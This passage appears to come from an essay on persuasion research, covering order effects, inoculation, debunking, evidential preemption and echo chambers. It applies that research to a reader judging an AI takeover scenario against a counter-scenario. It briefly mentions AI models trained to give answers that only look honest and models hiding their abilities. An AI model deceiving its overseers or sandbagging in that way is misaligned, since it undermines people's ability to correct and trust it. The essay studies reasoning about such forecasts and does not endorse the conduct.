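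Miller and Campbell also tested how much people remembered, and memory did not account for the changes in opinion, which weakens the explanation. People may forget why an argument impressed them faster or slower than the impression itself fades. The observed effects of delay are therefore a better guide than the theory used to explain them.

Nora reads her two accounts a week apart, so her case falls in one of the bottom two rows. If someone asks for her opinion just as she finishes the second account, she will probably favour it. A week later, that preference should have mostly faded. An experimenter who asked only once could report a strong order effect or none, depending on when they asked.

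### Messages that compete over days and weeks

Unlike jurors, who hear a case once, people hear about politics for months. In 2010, Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested whether the order of arguments matters in that setting. They ran two experiments, one on the Patriot Act, an American surveillance law, and one on limits to urban growth. Some participants got arguments for and against in the same session, while others got them in separate sessions, days or weeks apart.

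Opposing arguments presented in the same session cancelled out, as they would for a Bayesian reader who found them equally strong. When the arguments were presented at different times, most people gave more weight to the latest one. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) attribute this to earlier arguments becoming harder to recall.

A minority, who formed an opinion as they read, did the opposite and held on to their first view. Chong and Druckman created this difference in their Patriot Act experiment by asking some participants to judge how far each argument changed their support for the law, and others to rate how dynamic each argument's wording was. The first group formed an opinion they could keep after forgetting the reasons for it. The second group had to form one later from what they still remembered, which was mostly the newest argument.

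Chong and Druckman conclude in *Counter-Framing Effects* that a campaigner's best way to answer an opponent depends on the audience, because people motivated to form strong opinions from the first message tend to defend them against later ones.

This complicates any experiment that asks Nora for an estimate between the two accounts, because having to name a number is likely to make someone form an opinion. If she had only been enjoying the story, she might now have an opinion to defend. The researcher could test for this effect by asking only half of the readers for an estimate at the midpoint.

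Chong and Druckman tested competing messages without inoculation. Niederdeppe, Gollust and Barry (2014) added an inoculation message in a two-wave online experiment on taxing sugary drinks at a penny an ounce. They compared people who saw various combinations of arguments for the tax, arguments against it and the inoculation message with people who saw none of these. The inoculation message named soda companies as the tax's main opponents, described their motives, and used strong arguments for the tax to refute the arguments against it.

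Medical Xpress' *Like the flu shot, message inoculation won't last forever* (2014) reports that people who had just read the inoculation message supported the tax more than the control group did. The gain disappeared when they encountered strong arguments against the tax seven days later, and further messages in favour did not restore it. In some conditions, the opposing messages were more numerous as well as last, because the researchers had matched their volume to the advertising in places where such taxes had been proposed and had failed.

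For the advocates, this is certainly a failure of inoculation. But a Bayesian reader who reads equally strong messages for and against a tax will also end up with the view she started with. To show that the last message had more influence because it came last, the experimenters would have needed a group that read the same messages in reverse order.

The same ambiguity affects Nyhan's (2024) study with a group of Dartmouth undergraduates. Inoculation made people's beliefs about climate change more accurate, but it did not reduce the harm that misinformation did to those beliefs. This happens when each message has its full effect and nobody has become resistant.

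Scully and colleagues followed up this research with a much larger sample in an Australian radio experiment, which measured the size of these effects. Among people who returned after about two weeks, support for the policies averaged 4.87 on a seven-point scale before the industry spokesperson's interview and 3.79 after it. People who had heard the refutations finished 0.31 points above the control group. Those who had heard only one-sided arguments for the policy finished 0.26 points above it, and the difference between those two groups was too small to be reliable. People who had heard the refutations combined with the mother's story also finished 0.28 points above the control group, though this combination failed to protect their low opinion of the industry.

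Every group lost about a point, and the best preparation reduced that loss by less than a third of a point. Scully and colleagues suggest that the spokesperson's message was powerful partly because it was the most recent. But the study had no comparison group without the interview, so some of the drop might have happened anyway over the two weeks.

One-sided arguments also did nearly as well as refutations here. McGuire expected something like this for subjects people already know are controversial, and AI is surely one by now.

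Ivanov, Pfau and Parker found stronger support for inoculation in *Can Inoculation Withstand Multiple Attacks?*, a four-phase experiment with 433 people and more than one attack. A second attack removed some of the protection, but people who had read refutations still held on to their attitudes better than people who had read supportive messages, had read a defence only after being attacked, or had read nothing. Unlike Nora, the participants had established attitudes to protect.

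### Warning before and correcting after

A counter-scenario that Nora reads after *AI 2027* works more like debunking, or correcting a claim people have already seen, than like prebunking. McGuire found no appreciable difference between a defence given before an attack and one given after it, and most misinformation research since then has found prebunking and debunking about equally effective.

Either a warning before the message or a correction after it could plausibly work better. A reader who has been warned can start arguing against the message before she accepts it. If she is corrected afterwards, she can compare the claim with the answer and see exactly which part of the claim to drop. But corrections seldom work completely, because people often keep relying on a claim after accepting that it was wrong. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

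*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with a total of 1,223 American adults. The researchers had ChatGPT write a misleading article in favour of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. They chose the subject because most people have heard of it but have no firm view on it, so their participants are quite like Nora.

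In the first experiment, with 603 people, some participants read a 174-word inoculation before the article. It explained that AI systems can repeat the biases of the text they learn from and can produce falsehoods. The inoculation lowered people's trust in AI-generated information but had no detectable effect on how far the article swayed their views on economics. Neither a passage praising AI systems nor ChatGPT's usual disclaimer that it can make mistakes changed people's trust or the article's influence. The article was about as persuasive under a human byline as under ChatGPT's.

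The second experiment, with 620 people, used an article full of invented experts and statistics. The inoculation, now 301 words long, warned about that kind of fabrication. Other participants instead read a 77-word debunking after the article, which told them that fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading and listed the main criticisms of trickle-down economics. Another group read both the inoculation and the debunking.

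Again the inoculation lowered trust without significantly reducing the article's influence (d = 0.25, p = 0.07), while the debunking did reduce it (d = 0.36, p = 0.008). The direct comparison between them found no reliable difference (p = 0.41), so these results don't show that correcting works better than warning.

Judging roughly from the test statistics, the inoculation removed about 30% of the article's influence, the debunking 43%, and the two together 76%. The influence that remained after both was too small to distinguish from none. The combined figure is close to the sum of the other two, so each measure seems to have contributed about as much alongside the other as it did alone. With groups of about a hundred, the real figures could be considerably higher or lower.

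The inoculation and the debunking also differed in content, not just timing. The inoculation criticized the source and didn't cover economics, whereas the debunking addressed the argument. Spearing and colleagues suspect that people who had learned to distrust AI still couldn't find the flaws in the case for trickle-down economics because they didn't know enough about it. A fairer test of timing would give the same 77 words to one group before the article and to another group after it.

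Later experiments with the same approach had more success. In *Active Inoculation Against AI-Generated Misinformation*, 400 people read either a neutral article or a misleading one about nanoparticles in sunscreen. A warning about AI-generated information reduced trust and the article's influence, and it had a larger effect when paired with an educational activity. *AI-Podcast Misinformation* tested a podcast on the same subject with 500 participants. Both kinds of warning weakened the podcast's influence, but only the one without the activity significantly reduced trust in AI-generated information. Neither warning fully removed the misleading message's influence in either experiment.

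People can distrust a source and still absorb its argument, or resist the argument while trusting the source about as much as before. So lowering Nora's opinion of Kokotajlo or Narayanan beforehand is an unreliable way to protect her from what they wrote. Telling her what is wrong with a particular step in the argument is more likely to work, and it can wait until she has read the account. She will then know which step the criticism refers to, which may help when the step is buried in a story.

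### The reader whom every rebuttal convinces

If corrections work so well, a reader can end up believing whoever corrected her last. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, Scott Alexander describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who claimed that cosmic catastrophes shaped ancient history, and finding him obviously right. Then he read the rebuttals and couldn't believe he had been so foolish. The rebuttals to those rebuttals made him feel silly for having doubted Velikovsky, and he went back and forth like this for several more rounds.

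This is a pure recency effect. Each book reset his confidence, like the texts that replaced q in Jeffrey's rule, instead of adjusting the view he had formed from earlier books. More reading could not settle the matter, because his opinion depended on which book he read last.

He escaped by reading other cranks. Several were nearly as persuasive as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another. Noah's Flood could not be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. So he learned that his feeling of being convinced was worth very little in ancient history, and he decided to believe the professors. If false arguments produce that feeling as often as true ones, he writes, "I should ignore it and stick with my prior."

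Under Bayes' rule, being convinced then multiplies the odds by one. Nora could make a less extreme assumption, that a skilled writer could convince her of a true account of AI nine times in ten and of a false one eight times in ten. Being convinced by the takeover narrative should then multiply her odds by 9/8, raising her probability from 20% to 22% rather than to 33%. Any facts in the text that she can check for herself still count separately and in full.

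A reader could also test how easily she is persuaded by reading several conflicting accounts. If she reads five accounts of the 2030s, at most one of which can be true, and each persuades her while she is reading it, she has been wrongly persuaded at least four times. She can find this out with little effort, and she then knows roughly how much to discount a sixth account.

She can't so easily copy his way of settling the question. Archaeologists agree about Velikovsky, but AI forecasters disagree about takeover, so deferring to them gives her a range of answers. She also has no firm prior to stick with. The 20% was a convenient number for the arithmetic, and a real reader might be unable to say whether she began at 5% or 40%.

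If Nora reads *AI 2027*, believes it, and only then decides that clever arguments prove nothing, she will apply that policy only to the counter-scenario. She will feel prudent, but she will have replaced extreme recency with extreme primacy. To treat the two accounts fairly, she has to discount the first as much as the second, which means going back to what she thought before she read either.

Alexander himself limits this advice. He trusts his own reasoning on most subjects and gives up on it mainly in unfamiliar fields that are notorious for deceptive arguments. He also thinks that people who never learn this helplessness are more likely to fall for terrible ideas, but are the only ones who can discover that something everybody believes is wrong. If a takeover is coming, a public that ignored every strange-sounding argument would be among the last to notice.

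### Predictions for both orders

Without a direct test, this section extrapolates from research on juries, taxes and trickle-down economics. Nora again starts at 20%, and she reads one account that doubles her odds and another that halves them. The percentages below are where she would end up under some simple assumptions.

| Reader and timing | Takeover narrative first | Counter-scenario first |
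|---|---|---|
| Bayesian reader, any timing | 20% | 20% |
| One sitting, asked at once | 20% | 20% |
| One sitting, asked a week later | 22% | 18% |
| Weeks apart, asked on finishing | 15% | 26% |
| The same, with inoculation | 18% | 22% |
| Weeks apart, mind made up after the first | 26% | 15% |

If she reads both accounts in one sitting, their effects should roughly cancel, as they did in Chong and Druckman's experiments. The third row assumes that a week later the first account keeps 60% of its effect on her (measured in doublings of the odds) and the second keeps 40%, to allow for the advantage of going first in the vaporizer trial. This row is the least certain because it rests largely on one old experiment.

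In the fourth row, the readings are weeks apart, and half of the first account's effect is assumed to have faded by the time Nora finishes the second, so the account she read last has the larger effect. The fifth row adds inoculation: the first account cuts the effect of the second by a third. Refutational defences achieved about that much in the Dutch replication of McGuire, but with beliefs that people already held, so the figure is generous for Nora. The second account still has the larger effect, though by less. To cancel the advantage of coming last, the first account would have to cut the second's effect by half, just as its own protection was starting to wear off.

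The last row is for a reader who made up her mind after the first account. The first account kept its full effect on her, and the second had only half of its full effect. Her results are the mirror image of the forgetful reader's.

The effects of the two accounts may also fade at different speeds. Scully and colleagues cite evidence that the persuasive effect of stories can grow over time. If the effect of *AI 2027* did not fade while Nora waited to read the counter-scenario, she would finish at 20% instead of 15%. A counter-scenario that was read first but written like a policy paper would not have this advantage. News reports could keep either account fresh in her mind, and in late 2026 they would mostly have reminded her of the takeover narrative.

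The firmest of these predictions is that order matters more when Nora reads the two accounts weeks apart than when she reads both in one evening, provided someone asks her soon after the second. The direction of the effect is harder to predict because it depends on how she reads. If half of a group read in the way the fourth row describes and half in the way the last row describes, both orders would average about 21%. An experimenter who looked only at the averages would report that order made no difference, although it had moved every reader by 11 points.

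## Whether a warning gives a reason to discount later arguments

Some readers favour the last account they read because they have forgotten the earlier ones, and others favour the first because they have committed to it. Neither is a good reason to favour either account. But the philosopher Endre Begby argues that a speaker can give people a good reason to discount the other side just by telling them in advance what it will say.

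Evidential preemption, as Begby (2021) describes it in *Evidential Preemption*, has the standard form "my opponents will tell you that q; but I say p", where q seems to count against p. The speaker mentions q to make the audience less likely to doubt p, implying that q is misleading or that she allowed for it before she made up her mind.

In *Against Evidential Preemption*, Butzer (2024) repeats one of Begby's examples. In 2015 the American pundit Bill O'Reilly told his audience that wages had fallen under President Obama. He predicted that Obama would blame the recession he had inherited, but said the real causes were machines replacing people and the high cost of doing business. O'Reilly gave no reason to reject the recession as an explanation.

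Begby separates neutralising evidence from discrediting its source. A speaker neutralises contrary evidence q by acknowledging that apparently sincere and knowledgeable people will bring it up, while still asserting her own claim p. She doesn't have to deny q or argue against it. To discredit the source, she attacks the people who will say q. For example, she neutralises by saying "Sceptics will tell you that factories can't change this fast, but they can", and discredits by saying "The sceptics are in the pay of the AI companies". Most of the philosophical dispute is about neutralising, which is more puzzling because the speaker offers so little against q.

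### Begby's two arguments

One argument starts from trust. Applied to Nora, it goes like this:

1. Nora is justified in believing p because a speaker has told her so.
2. Whatever justifies her trust in the speaker about p also justifies her trust in the speaker's view of all the evidence about p.
3. The warning about q is part of that view.
4. So, unless she has some separate reason for doubt, she is justified in accepting the warning as well, and q need not change her mind when she hears it.

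The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which is fairly plausible. If Nora suspected that her doctor had never read about a drug's side effects, she would trust the prescription less. Begby thinks any doubt about a speaker's grasp of the evidence should lower trust in what she asserts by the same amount, so a hearer can't accept the assertion while rejecting the warning.

His other argument is based on surprise. Under Bayes' rule, unexpected evidence can change a belief more than expected evidence. If a speaker announces q in advance, the hearer expects it, so q should change the hearer's mind less when it arrives than it would have without the announcement.

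Begby recognizes that manipulators could use preemption, which he calls "epistemic grooming" when it is exploitative. But he also thinks it can guide people who don't know enough to judge the evidence themselves. Nora probably does this herself when she warns her pupils that they will find a certain forged letter quoted all over the internet. They can't yet recognize the forgery on their own, and they would be worse off without the warning.

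Begby's book *Prejudice* applies the argument to a child who reasonably trusts adults. If those adults pass on a prejudice and warn that others will deny it, the child may be justified both in holding the prejudice and in dismissing the denials. McKenna, reviewing the book, replies that something is still wrong with a believer whose situation leaves most of her beliefs on a subject false, however well they fit her evidence. Even if Begby is right and Nora is justified, she has only done her best with what she was told and could still be badly wrong about AI.

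### Passers-by and professors

Butzer accepts that preemption often works as rhetoric but denies that it gives anyone a reason to discount later arguments. In his first example, a stranger tells him that it is 2 PM and warns him that others may say it is 4 PM. He would have believed her without the warning, but now he ought to trust her less, because she has told him that people disagree about the time.

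Begby anticipated this kind of case. He says it lacks a back story about why others would be wrong about something so trivial, or would want to mislead. He expects preemption to work best where people already assume antagonism, as in politics. The debate over AI would qualify, since each camp has a story about the other's motives.

Butzer then turns to a contentious subject, the US Supreme Court's 2022 decision to overturn *Roe v. Wade*. Knowing little about it, he imagines asking a passer-by. She says that the court should have respected precedent, but that others will defend the decision because *Roe* was wrongly decided. If the next person he asks does defend the decision, it would be absurd to ignore that person because the passer-by had predicted it.

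If a professor of constitutional law says the same words instead, her listener can reasonably disregard television pundits and the regulars at his local bar. But he could have disregarded them even if she had given her opinion without mentioning opponents, because she is an expert. If a second professor of equal standing disagrees with her, her warning gives him no reason to dismiss the second professor. It also wouldn't help her to say in advance that "other constitutional law professors" might disagree, because she would only be telling him that experts are divided, which weakens her own testimony.

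Butzer argues that anyone who announces that others disagree with her gives evidence against her own claim, and that a rational hearer takes this into account immediately. On this view, Begby is right that the objection itself should change little when it comes, but he overlooks the drop in confidence that the announcement should already have caused.

Thomas Kelly had made a similar objection in 2024. In his example, Smith and Jones are equally expert, each is ready to preempt the other's arguments, and a coin toss decides whom you meet first. If preemption gives you a real reason to discount later arguments, you should end up agreeing with whomever you met first. Kelly finds that close to absurd. He appeals to the principle that the order in which people acquire evidence makes no difference to what they should believe. A Bayesian reader of two AI scenarios satisfies this principle.

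In reply, Begby agrees about the coin toss, but says preemption needs the right background. He suspects, though he calls this hardly more than a hunch, that order may matter when much of the evidence is about other evidence, such as how reliable a source is. He also denies that the warning has to come first, because if told that Jones disagrees, Smith can still answer, "Well, he would say that, wouldn't he?" Begby thinks preemption is at its best when you have good reason to trust Smith and know nothing about Jones. Smith then warns you that Jones is unreliable, and without that warning you might have taken Jones seriously.

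Butzer thinks Kelly relies too heavily on the principle about order, since someone who believes in preemption may well reject it. He gives the same answer as before to the case of the unknown Jones, that you should lower your confidence a little as soon as you hear that Jones will disagree.

That seems right if Smith only predicts what Jones will say. But in Begby's description, Smith also asserts that Jones's contrary testimony is unreliable. That is new information, and if you have good reason to trust Smith about it, you have good reason to discount Jones. This is closer to discrediting a source than to neutralising evidence, though, and its weight depends on how well Smith knows Jones.

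### What a forecast of objections is worth

A small calculation shows where Begby's argument from surprise holds. Suppose Nora is at 33% after reading a takeover narrative. She thinks there is a 90% chance that a well-informed outsider would object to it if no takeover were coming. If one were coming, she thinks the chance would be only 45%, because the evidence would have won many such people over. Writing T for a coming takeover and O for the objection, Bayes' rule gives

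P(T | O) = P(T) × P(O | T) / P(O) = 0.33 × 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.20

so the objection takes her back to 20%, where she began.

Begby's point concerns P(O), the 0.75 in the denominator. A warning can push it up to 1, but then P(O | T) has to rise to 1 as well, because something certain to happen is certain whether or not a takeover is coming. The objection then changes nothing when it arrives. Whether Nora should still be at 33% by that time depends on what the warning taught her:

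| What Nora learns from the warning | After the warning | After the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the authors would have included it anyway | 33% | 20% |
| That the outsider does object | 20% | 20% |
| That the outsider would object whether or not a takeover were coming | 33% | 33% |

The middle row is Butzer's account, in which the warning only makes the drop happen earlier. Nora is justified in staying at 33% only in the last row, where the chance of an objection is 90% either way. That is a substantial claim about the critics, and merely predicting that they will object does not support it. If Nora thought that claim had an even chance of being true, the objection should lower her to about 27%.

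She can test herself by imagining that Narayanan had read *AI 2027* and announced that it had convinced him. On the numbers above, an outsider's agreement would take her from 33% to 73%. If his agreement would make her more worried, then his disagreement has to make her at least slightly less worried.

All this concerns only the fact that somebody objects, but the objection may also contain evidence. The objection about car plants, for instance, rests on historical fact. A forecast can make it unsurprising that a sceptic raises that fact, but this doesn't make the fact weaker evidence. If Nora has already learned it from *AI 2027* and allowed for it, she shouldn't count it again, but that is because she already has the evidence, not because she was warned about sceptics.

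### Two opening lines

A takeover narrative might open with "Sceptics will call this science fiction", and a counter-scenario with "Alarmed readers will cite surveys in which AI experts say they are worried". Both lines have the form Begby describes, but they differ considerably in what they entitle Nora to discount later.

People would call a detailed story about superintelligence science fiction whether or not it was going to come true. Suppose the chance is 95% if it is and 98% if it isn't. Hearing the phrase should then lower Nora's estimate by less than one percentage point, with or without the warning. So the opening line doesn't harm her judgement as long as she applies it only to that phrase. The danger is that she also dismisses the objection about car plants as just another "science fiction" remark, which the opening line gives her no reason to do.

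Expert worry is more informative, because experts would probably worry more if there were something to worry about. Suppose Nora has read the counter-scenario first, puts the chance of a takeover at 11%, and thinks a worrying survey result is twice as likely if a takeover is coming as if it isn't. Such a result should raise her estimate to about 20%. She already knew that alarmed readers would mention the survey, but she can't infer from this why the experts answered as they did.

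The counter-scenario would justify discounting the survey only if it included an argument that the experts would have sounded worried either way. For example, worried experts might have been more willing to fill in the questionnaire, or the wording of the question might have pushed the numbers up. Nora could check the response rate and read the question herself. If the complaint held up, the survey would deserve less weight, whether or not anyone had predicted that it would be cited.

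A writer who wants to look prepared will naturally predict a weak objection. The science-fiction line is an example, and somewhat resembles the caricature about the printer. The line about surveys is better because it raises a stronger objection, but so far it only mentions it.

### When experts of similar standing wrote both

If Nora trusts the authors on both sides equally, she is in the same position as the person who consulted two law professors. Each side predicted that the other would object, and both were right, so their warnings cancel out, no matter which came first.

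Philosophers disagree about how experts should respond to each other's disagreement. On the Equal Weight View, which *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* largely supports, each should give the other's opinion as much weight as his own. *Peer disagreement and higher-order evidence* (Kelly 2010) objects that this view considers only how opinion is distributed, and ignores whether one expert has assessed the evidence correctly and the other hasn't. Kelly's Total Evidence View counts the original evidence as well as the disagreement. The two views differ less for a layperson, because she often can't tell which expert has assessed the evidence better. But where she can follow a particular step in the argument, Kelly's view gives her a reason to use it to decide between them.

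*From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers* (Begby, 2022) argues that people can't decide whose judgment to treat as equal to their own without relying on what they already believe. If I have good reason to believe something, I also have some reason to think that a person who shares my view is better informed than one who rejects it. People who disagree with me on issue after issue may come to look reliably wrong, and then their opposition can make me more confident. Begby thinks this can be perfectly rational if my starting belief is justified.

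Nora had no such belief until she read the first account. If she now uses *AI 2027* to decide which experts to trust, she counts the same text twice, once as evidence about takeover and again as a reason to distrust anyone who disputes it. She would do better to judge the authors on things that don't depend on who is right about takeover, such as how their forecasts for specific dates have turned out or whether they have studied how organisations take up new technology. Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI and Narayanan's work on how inventions spread probably make each of them more credible on some steps of the story than on others.

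### The dogmatism paradox

A much older puzzle, which Gilbert Harman credited to Saul Kripke, leads to a similar conclusion without involving a speaker. If I know that something is true, any evidence against it must be misleading. I should disregard evidence that I know is misleading. So once I know something, I can disregard all future evidence against it. Each step looks reasonable, but the conclusion would justify dogmatism.

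The blog post *The Kripke-Harman Dogmatism Paradox* (2011) sets out the standard solution to the paradox, which is that knowledge can be lost. If I know something now, I also know that evidence against it would be misleading. But when I get such evidence, my total evidence may no longer support my belief, and then I no longer know that the new evidence is misleading.

This reply addresses a reader who is already reading the counter-scenario. It does less for one who decides in advance never to open it, because she will never get the evidence that would have changed what she knows. Kripke had this kind of resolution in mind. An opening line about what sceptics will say could encourage that decision by making her feel she has already heard them.

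With AI takeover, though, the argument fails at its first step, because Nora doesn't know that a takeover is coming. She puts the probability at 33%, so she thinks it twice as likely that none is coming, in which case evidence against a takeover wouldn't be misleading. Preemption may tempt people because it lets someone reach the dogmatist's conclusion just by trusting a speaker, without knowing that the claim is true.

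### Echo chambers

A whole community can also issue the warning. Nguyen's *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* distinguishes a bubble, where people don't hear other voices, from an echo chamber, where they have learned to distrust them. If Nora has read only *AI 2027* because nobody mentioned any other account, she is in something like a bubble, and a link to the counter-scenario might be enough to get her out. If she belongs to a group that trusts its own members far more than outsiders and regards disagreement as a sign of dishonesty, the same link may strengthen her belief.

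Nguyen gives the example of a cult leader who teaches that ghosts from Mars control everyone outside the group. The leader adds that outsiders will deny that the ghosts exist and call the group a cult. When outsiders do this, their denial has no effect on the followers, who expected it. Nguyen says the followers even have some reason to trust the leader more, because the leader's prediction came true.

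A warning that others will disagree can't be much of a reason to discount their arguments. If a leader tells followers that outsiders will deny the ghosts exist, outsiders will do so whether the leader is a prophet or a fraud, so the successful prediction is hardly evidence for either. A forecast that sceptics will object to an AI scenario is even safer, since anyone who didn't object wouldn't be a sceptic. The AI Futures Project risked being wrong when it put dates on the automation of research. Readers can reasonably trust its authors more or less according to how those dates turn out, but should not trust them more for predicting that people would disagree.

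One opening line isn't enough to show that a group is an echo chamber, and *AI 2027* came with a plan to award prizes for the best rival scenarios, which would be odd in one. Distrusting outsiders doesn't prove a group wrong either. Nguyen points out that an opponent of the Nazis in Germany during their rise would have done well to distrust most of the people around him. An echo chamber is dangerous because its members distrust all outsiders just for being outsiders, whatever they know.

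### Reasons the reader can check

Begby describes preemption as a kind of epistemic inoculation. It includes a warning that an attack is coming, which may produce a sense of threat, but it lacks the other half of McGuire's refutational defence, an answer to the attack.

This suggests testing any passage that deals with opponents in advance by asking how much reason it would give a reader to believe it if an anonymous stranger had written it. "Sceptics will say that research can't go that fast, but they're mistaken" would then give Nora almost none, because she was relying on the writer's judgement. "Coding is only half of research, so making it thirty times faster merely doubles the overall speed" would still give her an argument, because the arithmetic doesn't depend on who wrote it. The first sentence would also fit the opposing account with two words changed ("Alarmists will say that research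 can go that fast, but they're mistaken"), so it can't help her choose between the two accounts.

Whether a warning comes with a refutation matters most for readers who don't trust the writer. *When Truth Misleads* (2026) suggests, but does not test, that people may dismiss an inoculation, or even react against it, when they distrust the authority behind it. A bare warning gives these readers nothing to rely on except that authority, while a refutation gives them something they can check themselves.

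Few refutations pass the test completely. Nora can do the sum about coding, but she has to take somebody's word that coding is half of research. Nguyen makes the same point about climate science, where even a researcher who has helped to drill an ice core relies on statisticians, chemists and programmers to interpret it. A good refutation can narrow what she has to trust to something specific, like that one half, which she can look up or ask someone else about. This helps only if she does the checking, because a reader who is reassured by a formula without working through it is trusting the author just as much as one who read only the warning.

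Nora, a historian, is better placed to check some parts of the passage on car factories in *AI 2027* than others. She can check the admission that no past conversion was as fast more easily than the reply about superintelligent managers. She can ask whether a lack of good management was ever what held such conversions up, but nobody has yet seen a superintelligence run a factory, so for the rest she has to decide how far she trusts the authors.

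## Whether resistance becomes entrenchment

Suppose Nora reads the counter-scenario first and puts the chance of an AI takeover at 10%. A week later she finishes *AI 2027* and still says 10%. A friend who found the story alarming calls her entrenched. The friend could mean any of four things:

- Nora's view has not changed.
- She is more certain of it than before.
- She responds less to good arguments against it.
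- She and the people who disagree with her have moved further apart.

Entrenchment means becoming both more certain and less responsive to good arguments. An unchanged view or a wider gap can occur without entrenchment, though people often take either as a sign of it.

For example, Nora's view may stay the same without anything else on the list happening. The passage about training that rewards answers which only look honest raises her estimate a little, and the speed the story requires of car factories lowers it by the same amount. She ends at 10%, but is less sure of the number because she has read a serious argument she can't answer. She would still revise it if a laboratory caught a model hiding its abilities. A colleague who was at 40% drops to 30% after reading the counter-scenario, so their estimates are now closer.

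The gap between two readers' beliefs can also widen when both respond properly to evidence. If one reader starts at 5% and another at 40%, and both see evidence that doubles their odds, they move to about 10% and 57%. The gap grows from 35 percentage points to about 48, although both gave the evidence the same weight.

Some standard measures mix these things. Fransen and colleagues used McGuire's 15-point scale, on which 13 to 15 means "definitely true" and 10 to 12 means "probably true". A student who drops from 14 to 11 still holds the belief, but with less certainty. The word "resistance" is equally ambiguous. Briñol, Tormala and colleagues note that researchers have used it for an outcome (little or no change), a process such as arguing back, a wish not to be persuaded, and a lasting quality of an attitude or a person. Most inoculation experiments measure the outcome, but the worry about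 entrenchment is about the lasting quality.

### What withstanding an argument does to certainty

In several experiments by Zakary Tormala and Richard Petty, reported in *What doesn't kill me makes me stronger* (2002), people who resisted a persuasive message became more certain of their original attitude, but only if they noticed that they had resisted and believed the attack was strong. If they thought it was weak, their certainty did not change. *Meta Cognition and Resistance to Political Persuasion*, which applies these findings to voters, explains that people take resisting successfully as a sign that their view must be correct. They then become harder to persuade the next time and more likely to act on the view.

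Tormala and Petty later ran four experiments with Joshua Clarkson on people who thought they had resisted a message badly, for instance because their objections seemed weak. The message had not changed these people's minds, but they became less certain of their views, and a later attack persuaded them more easily.

For Nora, who has just withstood *AI 2027* and is still at 10%, the two sets of findings predict different things depending on how she thinks it went:

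| How Nora sees her own resistance | Her certainty | Effect of a second takeover narrative |
|---|---|---|
| She answered a strong case well | Rises | Smaller |
| She answered a weak case well | Stays the same | About the same |
| She held out with poor objections | Falls | Larger |
| She didn't notice resisting anything | Stays the same | About the same |

An experimenter who asked only for her estimate would record the same resistance in every row. A refutational defence probably makes the top row more likely, because it supplies good answers in advance and presents the opposing case as worth answering. This is an inference, since these experiments were about resistance in general, not inoculation.

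The extra certainty is partly reasonable. If a convincing case for takeover exists, the best-known account should contain much of it, so finding that account unconvincing is some evidence that no such case exists. But in these experiments, certainty depended on how strong people *believed* the attack to be. A sceptic could therefore make unpersuaded readers more certain just by introducing *AI 2027* as the other side's best argument. The authors' credentials could have a similar effect. In follow-up experiments, arguing against a message made people more certain only when the message came from a source with high expertise, and mainly when they had thought about it carefully. A reader absorbed in the plot may not argue against it enough to become more certain.

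*A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* (2008) proposes that certainty amplifies whatever effect an attitude already has, so it doesn't always make the attitude harder to change. If Nora mainly thinks both sides have a point, becoming more certain of that could keep her open to both.

### Whether inoculation widens the gap between groups

Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, measured the gap directly, using people's support for unregulated markets, which in the United States goes with doubt about climate change. They randomly assigned 392 Americans to read the 31,000-signature climate petition, an inoculation about fake experts, both, or neither. The inoculation's example was an old cigarette advertisement with the claim that 20,679 physicians approved.

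| Text | Estimated agreement among scientists | Acceptance of human-caused warming | Standard deviation of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 54.5% | 3.39 | 0.72 |
| Petition only | 44.5% | 3.29 | 0.97 |
| Inoculation only | 50.4% | 3.36 | 0.79 |
| Inoculation, then petition | 51.6% | 3.48 | 0.74 |

The petition alone hardly changed average acceptance of human-caused warming, because it lowered acceptance among strong supporters of free markets and raised it among people with little sympathy for free markets. This made the answers more spread out, as the last column shows. When the inoculation came first, the spread stayed near its usual level, and the gap between the two ends of the political scale was slightly smaller than among people who had read nothing.

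This result is encouraging but limited. The pattern was statistically reliable for estimated agreement and for acceptance, but not for support for climate policies. Cook and colleagues asked people about free markets after they had read the texts, and a passage about tobacco advertising might have changed their answers. In their other experiment, with 714 people and a news article that gave contrarians equal space, the inoculation had no detectable effect on the political gap.

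Elsewhere, inoculation seems to leave gaps between groups roughly unchanged. In the larger experiment with the same petition, *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* reports that inoculation preserved up to two-thirds of the effect of a message about the scientific consensus. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases*, a later review, adds that this held for both Democrats and Republicans. If both parties keep a similar amount of that effect, the gap between them hardly changes.

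*Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* came closer to the case of two rival stories, because it tested the same training on messages from two opposed camps. The training lowered people's ratings of how reliable the extremist messages were (1.95, against 2.30 in the control group) and their willingness to share them. It worked about equally well on both kinds of message, so a warning about technique need not favour one side. But people rated only misinformation, and a general increase in doubt would also have lowered their ratings.

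Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly measures outcomes related to polarization, not polarization itself. In *Inoculation reduces social media engagement with affectively polarized content*, Smith, Simchon and colleagues (2025) made a video about posts that insult political opponents, using "people in red ties" and "people in blue ties" to stand for the parties. Across three experiments with 3,276 people in Britain and the United States, inoculated people said they were less likely to engage with such posts. In three more experiments, with 1,878 people, the inoculation did not change how people wrote about the topic. This suggests that a warning can make people less willing to pass on insults without making their own writing less hostile. The study is unusually relevant to arguments about the future because the posts contained no false claims.

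*Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024) reports that prebunks written by a language model raised confidence in elections across party lines among 4,293 American voters. Higher confidence among voters in both parties doesn't by itself show that the two groups moved closer together.

*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated the effect of the YouTube prebunking videos with a model fitted to Twitter data. Segregation between groups of users fell in 46% of the runs, compared with the 50% expected if the videos had no effect. The model assumes that an effect measured on YouTube carries over to Twitter and lasts a month, so if anything it overstates the videos' effect.

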